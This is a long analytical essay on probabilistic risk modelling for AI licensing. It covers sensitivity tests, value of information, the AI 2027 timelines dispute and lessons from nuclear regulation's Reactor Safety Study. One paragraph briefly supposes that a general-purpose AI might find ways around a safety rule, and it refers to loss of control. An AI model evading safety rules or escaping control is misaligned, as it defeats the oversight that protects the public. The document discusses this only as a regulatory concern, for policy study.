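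Most bans have exceptions or conditions. According to Fry's summary of the Act, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing persons, prevent serious threats or identify suspects in serious crimes. The ban on manipulative systems applies only if they cause significant harm. Legislators evidently weighed harms and benefits when they wrote these provisions, but they did it once and in public, so an official under pressure to approve a particular product doesn't have to do it again.

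Touzet and colleagues want firm rules for the most severe AI risks and probabilistic estimates for the rest. They found this mix in all five industries they examined. An airliner must be able to keep climbing if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy requires evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and tests, to certify that a submarine can survive flooding, and it doesn't accept probability estimates.

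These examples support firm rules, but not the claim that the probability of the worst harms must be zero. An aircraft that passes the engine test can still crash in some other way. If the regulator demanded zero risk of serious harm, she would have to reject both options, since release carries a 1.0% risk and delay 0.6%. A ban works only on things people can choose not to do, which doesn't include having a rival.

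Firm guarantees are also harder to obtain for AI than for submarines. Engineers know which parts of a submarine keep the water out and can test them under pressure. Touzet and colleagues point out that a general-purpose AI system has too many possible uses for anyone to list every accident it must withstand. It may also find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. They call for research into systems that engineers could prove safe, but until that research succeeds, a regulator can't demand such proof without banning general-purpose AI systems altogether.

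A regulatory board that uses a probabilistic model can still forbid some conduct outright. It could rule that no developer may release a system while testers know of an unrepaired way around its safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, whatever harms and benefits the model estimates. The staff would then use their probabilities only for systems that met this condition. The rule would give developers a reason not to look very hard for faults, because a known fault would block release. The board would therefore have to decide how much testing to require, and for that it would need some idea of how likely the testers were to miss something.

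## Testing whether the recommendation survives changed assumptions

If the staff's figures are right, a board member who thinks serious harm would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's wait should vote to delay. Before she votes, she will want to know how easily a mistake in those figures could change the answer. The staff can find out through sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's assumptions to see how much its output or recommendation changes. The recommendation matters more to her, because an estimate of risk can double without affecting the decision, while a much smaller change to another assumption can reverse it.

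Write $r$ for the risk of serious harm if she releases the system now, and $q$, as before, for the amount by which a delay raises the rival's chance of release. Delay is the better option when

$$(r - 0.002 - 0.02q) \times 1{,}000 > 1.$$

Here 0.002 is the developer's own risk after a year's delay, 0.02 is the risk from the rival's system, and the 1 on the right is the loss from waiting. With the staff's invented figures of 0.010 for $r$ and 0.2 for $q$, the left side is 4.

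### One input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input and leave the rest alone. If $q$ rises to 0.3, the left side falls to 2. If $r$ falls to 0.008, it also falls to 2. Delay is still better in both cases.

Testing a few values like this is a little arbitrary, so analysts often work backwards and calculate the switching value, which is the value of an input at which the recommended option changes. The staff get these results:

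| Input | Staff's invented figure | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the regulator releases now ($r$) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Rise in the rival's chance of release ($q$) | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Risk from the rival's system | 2% | 3.5% |
| Developer's own risk after a delay | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Weight on serious harm | 1,000 | 250 |

Experts need to resolve a disagreement about $q$ only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the switching value, 0.35. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 lead to the same recommendation, but an estimate of 0.5 would change it.

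When reading the table, the board has to consider both how far each input must move to change the decision and how good the evidence for that input is. Distance alone makes $r$ look like the weak point, because the release risk needs to fall by less than a third, while $q$ has to rise by three-quarters. But $q$ could easily be wrong by that much, because the staff's evidence about the rival is mostly second-hand.

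### Changing the inputs together

Suppose that $q$ rises to 0.3 and $r$ falls to 0.008 at the same time. The left side drops to zero, so the regulator should release the system, although neither change reversed the recommendation on its own.

Staff who had written only "delay still better" beside each test would have missed this. If they had recorded the size of each change, they could have predicted it, because each one removed half of delay's original advantage of 4. They could have added the two changes together because the effects of $r$ and $q$ are additive here. In most risk models the inputs multiply, so the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects.

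In 2010 Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni used geometry to show how much an analyst misses by changing one input at a time. If the ranges of two inputs form the sides of a square, with her best guesses at the centre, she moves only left, right, up or down from the centre and never leaves the circle that just fits inside the square. That circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the circle becomes a ball that fills 52% of a cube. With ten, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space, and the tests reach only a few lines inside it.

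This exaggerates the problem if extreme combinations are very unlikely, since most of the missing space is in the corners. But the staff's recommendation fails in a corner. If $r$ could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2% and $q$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, with all values equally likely, release would be better in about 3% of the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation that varied both. All of those runs would have a low $r$ and a high $q$.

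The 3% figure assumes that the two inputs vary independently. Someone with a stake in the developer's success might sincerely believe both that the system is safe and that the rival is about to act. If a low $r$ always went with a high $q$, release would be better in 12.5% of the runs.

To see which inputs cause most of the spread in a simulation's results, analysts can calculate a first-order Sobol index for each one, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input $X_i$ and an output $Y$,

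$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The analyst holds $X_i$ at one value and averages the output over all the other inputs. She repeats this for other values of $X_i$, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of the output to get the index for $X_i$. If the inputs are independent, the indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall comes from interactions between inputs.

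The indices depend on which output the analyst chooses. If $Y$ is the size of delay's advantage, $r$ and $q$ each have an index of 0.5 and together account for all the variation. If $Y$ is which option is better, each has an index of only 0.14, and the remaining 72% comes from their interaction. She could truthfully tell the board that the inputs don't interact in her model, even though the decision depends mostly on whether both are wrong at once.

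These methods also show where accuracy matters less. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an error in an input is less of a worry if the model's result barely changes when that input varies widely. They also recommend checking whether the same inputs come out as most important when different experts supply the figures. A model that passes is at least coherent, though it could still be wrong about the world.

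### What is worth finding out

The regulator might prefer to investigate before she decides. The value of information is how much better she can expect to do if she learns something first. Write $V(a,\theta)$ for the value of option $a$ when the unknown quantity is $\theta$. The most she should pay to learn $\theta$ exactly is

$$E_\theta\big[\max_a V(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[V(a,\theta)\big].$$

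The first term is her average result if she chooses after learning $\theta$, and the second is her result if she has to choose beforehand.

With the narrow ranges above, learning $q$ alone is worth nothing to her because she would choose delay whatever its value. Even if $q$ were 0.3, delay would still be better at the average value of $r$. Learning $r$ alone is also worth nothing. Learning both is worth about 1% of the loss from a year's delay, or a little under four days of waiting.

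Suppose the staff's 0.2 hides a sharper disagreement, with a three-in-four chance that $q$ is 0.1 and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.5. The average is still 0.2. Measured in units of the loss from waiting a year, delay is better than release by 5 if $q$ is 0.1 and worse by 3 if $q$ is 0.5. Choosing delay without investigating gives an average gain of 3. Finding out $q$ first, and releasing if it is 0.5, raises the average gain to 3.75. Learning $q$ before deciding is therefore worth up to three-quarters of the loss from a year's delay.

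Real investigations are less reliable than that. An inquiry into the rival's plans that was right 80% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it reported that $q$ was 0.5, the regulator should consider that only 57% likely, and delay would still be slightly better. An inquiry that was right 90% of the time would be worth 0.3 times the cost of a year's delay. Before commissioning a study, the staff should therefore ask which result would change the decision and whether they would believe it.

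The calculation covers only questions already in the model. Investigators sometimes discover things they weren't looking for, and the formula doesn't count the value of those discoveries.

### How the averaging changed an AI estimate

After running a simulation, an analyst still has to decide how to summarise thousands of results. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, held an essay contest on AI risk. One entrant, a health economist, calculated that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. The Future Fund's own estimate was about 15%, and it had said that a figure as low as 3%, for example, would make it change direction.

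The economist had asked 42 readers of AI-risk forums to put a probability on each step of an argument much like Carlsmith's. A computer then created 5,000 imaginary respondents, taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen real respondent, and multiplied each one's answers to get an overall probability. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. One very low answer makes the overall probability low however high the others are, because no probability can exceed 100%. About half of the imaginary respondents therefore had an overall probability below 3%, while about 5% had one of 50% or more.

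The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each of the 5,000 totals into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same totals was 9.6%.

A regulator who goes by average outcomes still needs the ordinary average. If, hypothetically, half of the systems she licensed had a 0.1% risk of causing harm and the other half had a 10% risk, about 5% of them would cause harm, but the geometric mean of odds would give about 1%. Some forecasters have found that the geometric mean works well for combining several people's opinions about the same event, but that doesn't make it a good guide to how often harm will occur.

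Mixing the answers also lowered the estimate. One reader asked what would happen with two respondents, one who says 10% at each of six steps and one who says 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%. Mixing assumes that someone who is gloomy about one step is no more likely to be gloomy about the next. When another reader suggested a check, the economist recalculated the survey's result with each person's own answers kept together:

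| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The same 42 people's answers support anything from 1.6% to 17.3%, and only the bottom row of the table is below the Future Fund's 3%. The economist had already tried including only the self-described experts, substituting figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and merging some of the steps, and low-risk results remained common each time. The essay listed correlated answers as a weakness, but the comparison in the table came only after readers pressed the point.

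The economist thought readers should focus less on any average and more on the spread, and wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice is sensible when a funder can wait for the answer, but a regulator who has to decide this month still needs an average to weigh against the downsides of delay.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It was accompanied by a model that forecasts when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system able to do any coding task that the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model does not estimate risk, but a regulator deciding whether she can wait a year would want a forecast of this kind, and the argument over this forecast is unusually well documented.

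The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, which METR measures by how long the task takes a person. The forecast started at 15 minutes, with the length doubling in 4.5 months. The team gave about 45% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is then

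$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

After 45 months the task length becomes infinite. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that this happens on the same date whether AI systems start with tasks of 15 minutes or of a nanosecond. The team ran many simulations with different values for other inputs but held the 10% fixed. Changing it to 5% would have turned the 45 months into 90, and changing it to 15% would have turned them into 30. The published range of dates therefore left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

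The data also gave no reason to prefer this curve over others. titotal fitted it and a different curve, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 measurements, and the two matched the data about equally well. Yet by 2030 the task length becomes infinite on one curve and reaches only a few months on the other. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never, and endorsed none of them.

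The model's second version shows how a sensitivity test can reassure people when it shouldn't. The team assumed that AI scores on a test of research engineering would level off at 2.0, and reported that moving this limit between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But the forecast was about when AI would reach 1.5, the team's estimate of the best human score, and every limit they tried was above that. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never get there. (The simulations didn't use this curve directly, because each forecaster supplied a range of dates.)

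Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). titotal had run the model backwards and found that it implied AI tools were slowing research down in 2022. This was due to a bug, and fixing it pushed the forecast about nine months later. All the corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered his chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

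They defend the controversial curve and say they should have given it more weight. They argue that if an AI system were better than people at tasks of every length, there would be no length at which it started to fail, so the trend must at some point rise faster than any steady doubling. This is a reasonable argument for a curve of this general kind, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time, and they say they remain very unsure about the exact form.

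The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the project's original model in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a further update made the dates slightly earlier again. An official who needed to know whether to prepare for automated coding within ten years would have got much the same answer from every version, but a choice between a 2027 and a 2029 deadline would have depended on which version the official used.

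A second group, METR, has since tested the replacement with its own model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds the AI Futures Project's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". METR varied each input across its range while drawing the others at random, which avoids the main weakness of one-at-a-time tests. The two inputs that delayed automation most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly automation spreads as AI improves. The agreement is encouraging, but both models make automation depend on "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so both could be wrong if that is the wrong thing to measure.

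### Several models with different structures

The regulator's staff can test the structure of their own model by leaving parts of it out. They have added two large features to their original chain: release pressure, which makes safeguards fail together, and a rival that may respond to a delay. That gives four possible models, all with invented figures:

| | No rival | Rival responds ($q = 0.2$) |
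|---|---|---|
| **No release pressure** | Release 0.5%, delay 0.25%: delay is better | Release 0.5%, delay 0.65%: release is better |
| **Release pressure** | Release 1.0%, delay 0.2%: delay is better | Release 1.0%, delay 0.6%: delay is better |

The bottom right cell is the staff's current model. Removing the rival strengthens the case for delay, but removing the pressure reverses the recommendation. The decision may therefore depend on how much a developer's safeguards suffer when it is in a hurry, and the staff have no data on that. Three of the four models favor delay, but the staff shouldn't decide by majority, since the same few people drew all four.

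Jackson and colleagues say their workshop preferred using several models, partly because different questions call for different models. A model used to judge whether a system has crossed a risk threshold has to be accurate near that threshold, while a model used to choose between safeguards has to represent correctly how each one works.

The other reason is that comparing models exposes doubts about structure. Statisticians can combine them through Bayesian model averaging,

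$$P(H) = \sum_k w_k\,P(H \mid M_k),$$

where $M_k$ is one of the models and $w_k$ is the probability that it is the best one, given how well it has predicted so far. Jackson and colleagues point out that this has worked well for weather forecasts. But weather forecasters find out every day which model was right. For AI catastrophes the weights would be opinions, and an average would conceal the most useful result in the staff's table, which is that one model recommends the opposite of the other three.

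The workshop paper suggests that agreement between models on how options rank may matter more than agreement on numerical estimates. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks and still rank the same safeguard as more effective. A regulator who can afford only one safeguard could use that ranking to choose.

Knowing that different models rank the options' risks in the same order seems to be enough when the options cost about the same, but release and delay don't. Suppose another model put the risk at 0.10% under release and 0.06% under delay. Delay would still be safer, as in the staff's model, but the reduction in risk would be worth only 0.4 of the cost of waiting, so the regulator should release the system. The models need to produce the same ranking after costs are included, and that ranking depends on the size of the risk estimates as well as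 their order.

### Looking for policies that do tolerably well

In the critique, titotal advises people to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland agrees, but replies that the advice is hard to follow on its own. Someone who thought advanced AI equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000 years and someone who gave some weight to AI executives' short forecasts would both be extremely uncertain, but they would make very different plans.

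Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Analysts run each proposed policy through many possible futures without first deciding how likely those futures are. They look for the conditions that make a policy fail, then try to change the policy so that it fails less often or less badly. After that, they ask whether the conditions that still make it fail are likely enough to worry about.

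A RAND team led by David Groves applied the method to the Colorado River for a 2012 US government study. Officials in seven states disagreed about how much water the river would carry by 2060. The team combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from the past century's records, tree rings and climate models, and the method did not require anyone to decide which source was right.

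The upper states were most at risk of failing to deliver the water they owed downstream if the long-term flow averaged less than 13.8 million acre-feet a year and the driest eight years averaged less than 11.2 million. The states could therefore watch for signs that the river was getting that dry. Water conservation helped in most of the futures, so they could start it early and leave more expensive projects until those signs appeared.

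The hypothetical regulator could likewise look for options besides release and a year's delay. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the developer's risk only to 0.6%, but would be a quarter as likely to provoke the rival as a full year's delay. The table shows each option's regret in each future, which is how far it falls short of the best option in that future. The figures are invented, and one unit equals the loss from a year's delay.

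| Option | Regret if $q = 0.1$ | Regret if $q = 0.5$ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Delay three months | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Delay a year | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If the regulator trusts the staff's three-to-one odds that $q$ is 0.1, the year's delay is slightly better on average. Otherwise, a three-month delay is much safer, because it never leads to a very bad result. She and a sceptical colleague could agree on three months even if they disagreed about the rival.

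This method still involves probability, because someone has to decide which futures belong in the table. A future in which $q$ is 1 will dominate the worst-regret column even if nobody believes in it, but if the staff leave it out, they have in effect given it a probability of zero. The method also needs a model that can calculate the result of each future. All 23,508 futures for the Colorado were run through the same simulation of the river, which engineers had good reason to trust, but nobody has a comparable simulation of how AI developers and governments would behave.

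### What nobody thought to include

These tests cover only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. *AI 2027* tried several limits for its curve, but not the one that mattered. The regulator's staff have the same difficulty. None of their four models includes accidents during security testing, like those of 2026, so delay could come out best in all four and still be the wrong choice.

As with panels of experts, averaging more models doesn't remove the mistakes they share. If $n$ models have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

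$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of a single model's, slightly worse than two independent models would achieve, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Climate scientists have found that many of their models share code or ideas, so there is less separate evidence than the number of models suggests. AI risk modellers are a much smaller group, and several of their models have authors in common.

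Switching values offer a partial answer, because the staff can calculate one for a cause they haven't modelled. Delay lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points and would still be worthwhile if it lowered it by only 0.1. A danger that arises only under delay, such as an accident during testing, would therefore have to add more than 0.3 points to reverse the recommendation. Without building a detailed model, the staff can judge whether testing accidents could plausibly add that much risk, but someone has to raise the possibility first.

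The usual reply to this objection is that outsiders should propose the alternative structures. There is good evidence that this helps. One critic's spare-time work changed the *AI 2027* forecast more than the team's own checks had, and readers of the health economist's essay prompted the comparison that changed its result most. In both cases, outsiders could rebuild the model from the published working. A model for a licensing decision would probably contain a developer's confidential test results and perhaps secret intelligence about a rival, so few outsiders could check it as thoroughly.

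Outsiders can also have the same blind spots as insiders. Most of titotal's six curves share the assumption that METR's task lengths are a reasonable measure of progress, as titotal says. The staff would learn more from people with different experience, such as an accident investigator, a former official from the rival's country or someone who runs a hospital's computers. The staff should ask them how things might go wrong before showing them the diagram, because after seeing it most people will comment on the arrows already there.

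Some outsiders will also want a particular answer. A developer that wants its licence could pay consultants for a dozen models in which delay backfires. The staff would not have time to test them all, but would look careless if they ignored them. The staff could ask anyone who proposes a new model structure to explain how it would raise the risk of delay, or lower the risk of release, by at least 0.3 percentage points, and what evidence supports an effect of that size.

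## Using the result in a governance decision

Once the staff have tested their model, the regulator has to decide how far to rely on it, which depends on what she wants it for. An estimate good enough for choosing between two safeguards may be useless for judging whether a system is safe enough to sell.

### Three uses and the evidence they need

Suppose the regulator can require the developer to add one safeguard before release. The staff estimate that a better filter on the system's answers would cut the risk of serious harm from 1.0% to 0.7%, and that a team watching for misuse would cut it to 0.8%. (These figures, like all of the staff's, are invented.) If every estimate is three times too low, the filter is still better. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that lower bounds and rough directions may be enough for ranking safeguards. The ranking could still be wrong if an error affected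 one safeguard more than the other, for example if someone was likely to steal the system and run it without the filter. But the regulator would still have chosen a useful safeguard, and would have lost only the extra risk reduction the other one offered.

Checking a risk threshold is harder because the size of the estimate matters, and so does the doubt around it. Nuclear analysts often describe that doubt with an error factor $F$, the ratio between a figure they are 95% sure the risk doesn't exceed and their middle estimate $m$. If the uncertainty follows the usual lognormal curve, the average risk is

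$$m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}, \quad\text{where}\quad \sigma = \frac{\ln F}{1.645}.$$

Suppose the law forbids any release with a risk above 1%, and the staff's middle estimate for some other system is 0.3%:

| Error factor | Average risk | 95% sure the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.80% | 3% |

If the regulator has to be 95% sure, she can license the system in the first row but not the one in the second, even though both have the same middle estimate. Jackson and colleagues say that a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, which many current models may not provide.

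To justify a burdensome restriction, such as a year's delay, the regulator needs a good estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, and a defensible weight for comparing that reduction with the loss from waiting. She also has to explain both to the people the decision will hurt. The staff's case for delay rests partly on second-hand reports about a rival. That might be enough to justify a three-month delay that she can cut short, but it is weak support for a year-long one.

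### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators wanted accident probabilities long before anyone could calculate them. Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the early attempts. A 1957 study by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated alarming consequences for a worst-case accident, but there was no good way to estimate how likely one was. Some experts refused to offer a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be known. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission didn't publish the contractor's work.

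In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it. The commission refused but agreed to produce a new study, and in 1972 recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to lead it. More than 50 people worked on the Reactor Safety Study, which analysed two plants in detail. When the NRC published the study in October 1975, it said in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

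Critics thought the executive summary made the results look far more certain than they were. Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. They reported in September 1978 that they couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that it had greatly understated the margin of error. The data were often thin, and the analysts couldn't quantify failures with a common cause. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe.

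The group still credited the study with making thinking about reactor safety more rational and mapping many of the ways an accident could unfold. It thought that, with adequate data, fault trees and event trees were the best available tools for estimating the probabilities.

The NRC accepted these findings in a January 1979 policy statement. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it told its staff to keep using parts of the study where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of probabilistic methods. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1979), the commission's secretary, Samuel Chilk, instructed the staff to send the review and the new policy to everyone known to have received the original.

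The NRC had also asked its staff where they had relied on the study. They found many mentions but only three uses that needed another look. In one, they had used its estimate of core melts as a benchmark for a new safety objective. In another, they already believed that the backup power supplies at existing plants were safe enough, and had used the study to confirm it. This second use is more worrying for critics of modelling because the staff took reassurance from the study. In a memo, the staff acknowledged that the study might have improperly helped to allay some technical concerns.

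### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Misleading instruments led the operators to shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

The accident at Three Mile Island supported two conclusions of the Reactor Safety Study. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk, and the accident involved a small leak. The team had also expected the containment to hold in most accidents, and very little radiation reached the public. But it had analysed a different reactor design, and its model included no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps.

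The accident is a poor test of the study's numbers. Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at that rate the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5%. One accident can't show whether the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low. It was a fairer test of the study's ranking of small leaks above large ones, and it supported that ranking.

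Even so, a correct ranking didn't prevent the accident. The study had identified the danger of small leaks in 1975, and operators were still unprepared for one in 1979. It also identified a complete loss of power at a plant as a serious danger, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on this until 1988.

Both major investigations of Three Mile Island recommended wider use of probabilistic methods. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* cautions that this favorable outcome has made the method's success look inevitable, although it followed decades of failed attempts and political trouble.

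### Estimates that inform a decision without settling it

The NRC said in *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) that its staff should use risk estimates more, as far as the methods and data allow, but alongside the older rules. Those rules require a plant to withstand a fixed list of accidents, however unlikely, and to have several layers of protection in case one fails (defence in depth). The NRC had not revised the 1995 policy when its Office of the Inspector General (2021) reviewed it.

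The policy is stricter in its details than in its general principle. The NRC has safety goals for the industry, but in 1990 it told its staff not to use them for specific licensing decisions. It also declined to use calculated risk to define how serious a violation is. It said that a model's quality must match its proposed use, and that the studies plants had already done to look for weaknesses weren't a complete basis for decisions. But the NRC also argued that uncertainty exists under any form of regulation, and that risk models often reveal uncertainty that was already there.

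A 1998 guide let nuclear plant owners use risk estimates to support changes to their licences. An owner calculates how much a change would raise the risk of core damage, but must also show that the plant would keep its safety margins and layers of protection. The AI regulator could treat the staff's figures the same way, as one part of the case for delay. The NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* proposes that the amount of layered protection should depend on how uncertain the risk assessment is, and that officials should justify each layer with numbers where they can.

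The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has objected that the NRC required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations. It also complained that the calculations covered damage to the reactor core but ignored the used fuel stored nearby. The SaferAI proposal for developers to model their own risks would need to avoid both problems.

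The nuclear record supports modellers' view that formal models can rank dangers, but it also supports critics' distrust of the overall risk estimate. Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves had failed, and still understated its uncertainty. AI modellers have no comparable records for most of the links in their diagrams, and the systems change within months. An AI regulator therefore has less reason than the NRC did to trust an overall risk estimate, and should expect some of the rankings to be wrong too.

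### Justifying a restriction to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify the probabilities they act on because they think a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials need reasons they can give to the people a policy hurts, especially when it hurts some much more than others. Their example is that restricting the open release of AI models would hurt companies and individuals who stood to gain from those models. They don't mind companies using forecasts for their own decisions, and they ask for less justification when a policy is less drastic, such as preparing for economic disruption.

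Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But releasing a system also imposes risks on people who never agreed to it, and a reasonable person could reject the developer's belief that its safeguards will hold. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, suggests that until evaluation methods improve, developers of the most capable systems should have to show that a system is safe before they expand or release it.

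Laws often assign the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator can legitimately refuse a weak application. If a legislature set up a similar licence for AI, the regulator could delay a system that failed a published test without defending a forecast of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against an official who uses general powers to stop a whole line of research because a model's overall risk estimate looks high. It also applies to the legislators, who would have to justify the licensing law.

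In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers mainly when they face distrust from outsiders. A calculation lets an official seem to follow a rule when she is making a choice. Porter's best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict rules for cost-benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its dams and canals. French state engineers with more secure positions relied more on their own discretion.

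The history of the Reactor Safety Study fits Porter's account well. The Atomic Energy Commission had spent years doubting accident probabilities, and it committed to a large study after a senator asked for a report it didn't want to release. But Porter's account is only partly a criticism. A public calculation can also protect people from favouritism, because an official has to treat similar cases alike or explain why she hasn't. This protection matters when a regulator deals with a few rich companies.

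In a 2003 article, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, called for "technologies of humility", methods that start from what experts don't know. She suggested that officials ask how the problem has been framed, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and what society can learn from past failures, and she thought citizens should help answer. For the licence, that might mean asking hospital workers what happens to patients when computers are down for a week. Their answers could change what the board counts as serious harm, or reveal a route that the staff had left in the leak term. They would help much less in estimating the chance that a particular filter fails.

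Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that wider participation can make a decision more legitimate, but that it also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A regulator could reduce the problem by inviting the public in early, when the board is choosing harms and weights, before anyone knows which choice favours whom.

### Whether outsiders can contest a model

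Modellers answer the legitimacy objection by saying that explicit assumptions are easier to challenge than a private hunch. The nuclear case is a good test of this claim, and the results were mixed. Scientists found real faults in the Reactor Safety Study, and later analysts improved it. But the Lewis group had great difficulty following the study's reasoning from start to finish, and concluded that this had crippled many attempts to review it. The group also found that Rasmussen's staff had in some cases ignored or evaded good comments among the more than 1,800 pages the NRC received on the draft.

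Getting the summary withdrawn took a congressional committee chairman, seven experts and more than three years. An AI system might be obsolete by then. The outsiders who corrected the *AI 2027* forecast worked much faster, because they had the code and the forecasters replied to them. Written assumptions therefore help, as the modellers say, provided that critics can see them and somebody has to answer their criticisms.

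A licensing model would contain secrets. Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the broad findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. Participants thought that sharing a model's structure was often more useful and less dangerous than sharing its exact inputs. Under this approach, a member of the public could object that the staff's model omits testing accidents, but couldn't check the claim that the rival is 20 percentage points more likely to release if the regulator delays, which is one of the inputs most likely to be wrong.

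Somebody independent therefore has to check the hidden part. The workshop participants thought that no organisation should audit a developer it has worked for, and the paper's research agenda includes assigning auditors at random. The participants also wanted legal protection for people who report a danger before there is a fix. Some favoured a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to compare separate models, but noted that governments have pressed that panel towards cautious conclusions. AI companies and their home governments would have similar motives to press such a body.

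The regulator could adopt the remedy that the Lewis review implies by publishing the diagram, the reasons and the value weights, giving the rest to a paid outside panel, and requiring her staff to answer every substantial objection in writing before the board votes.

### Models and unaided judgement

A regulator who rejects the model still has to decide, so it matters how well people judge without one. Psychologists have studied a version of this question since the 1950s. They compare a professional's prediction about a person with a formula's prediction based on the same information, then check both against what happens.

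In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with professionals' judgments, on subjects ranging from medical diagnoses to students' grades. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the professionals in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas.

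This is strong evidence against trusting confident experts in general, but it applies poorly to AI catastrophe. Most of the formulas came from past cases with known outcomes. A psychologist predicting which prisoners will reoffend can fit a formula to thousands of released prisoners and test it on others, but nobody can do this with past AI catastrophes. The probabilities in the staff's model come from expert judgement, so the comparison is between two ways of using judgement.

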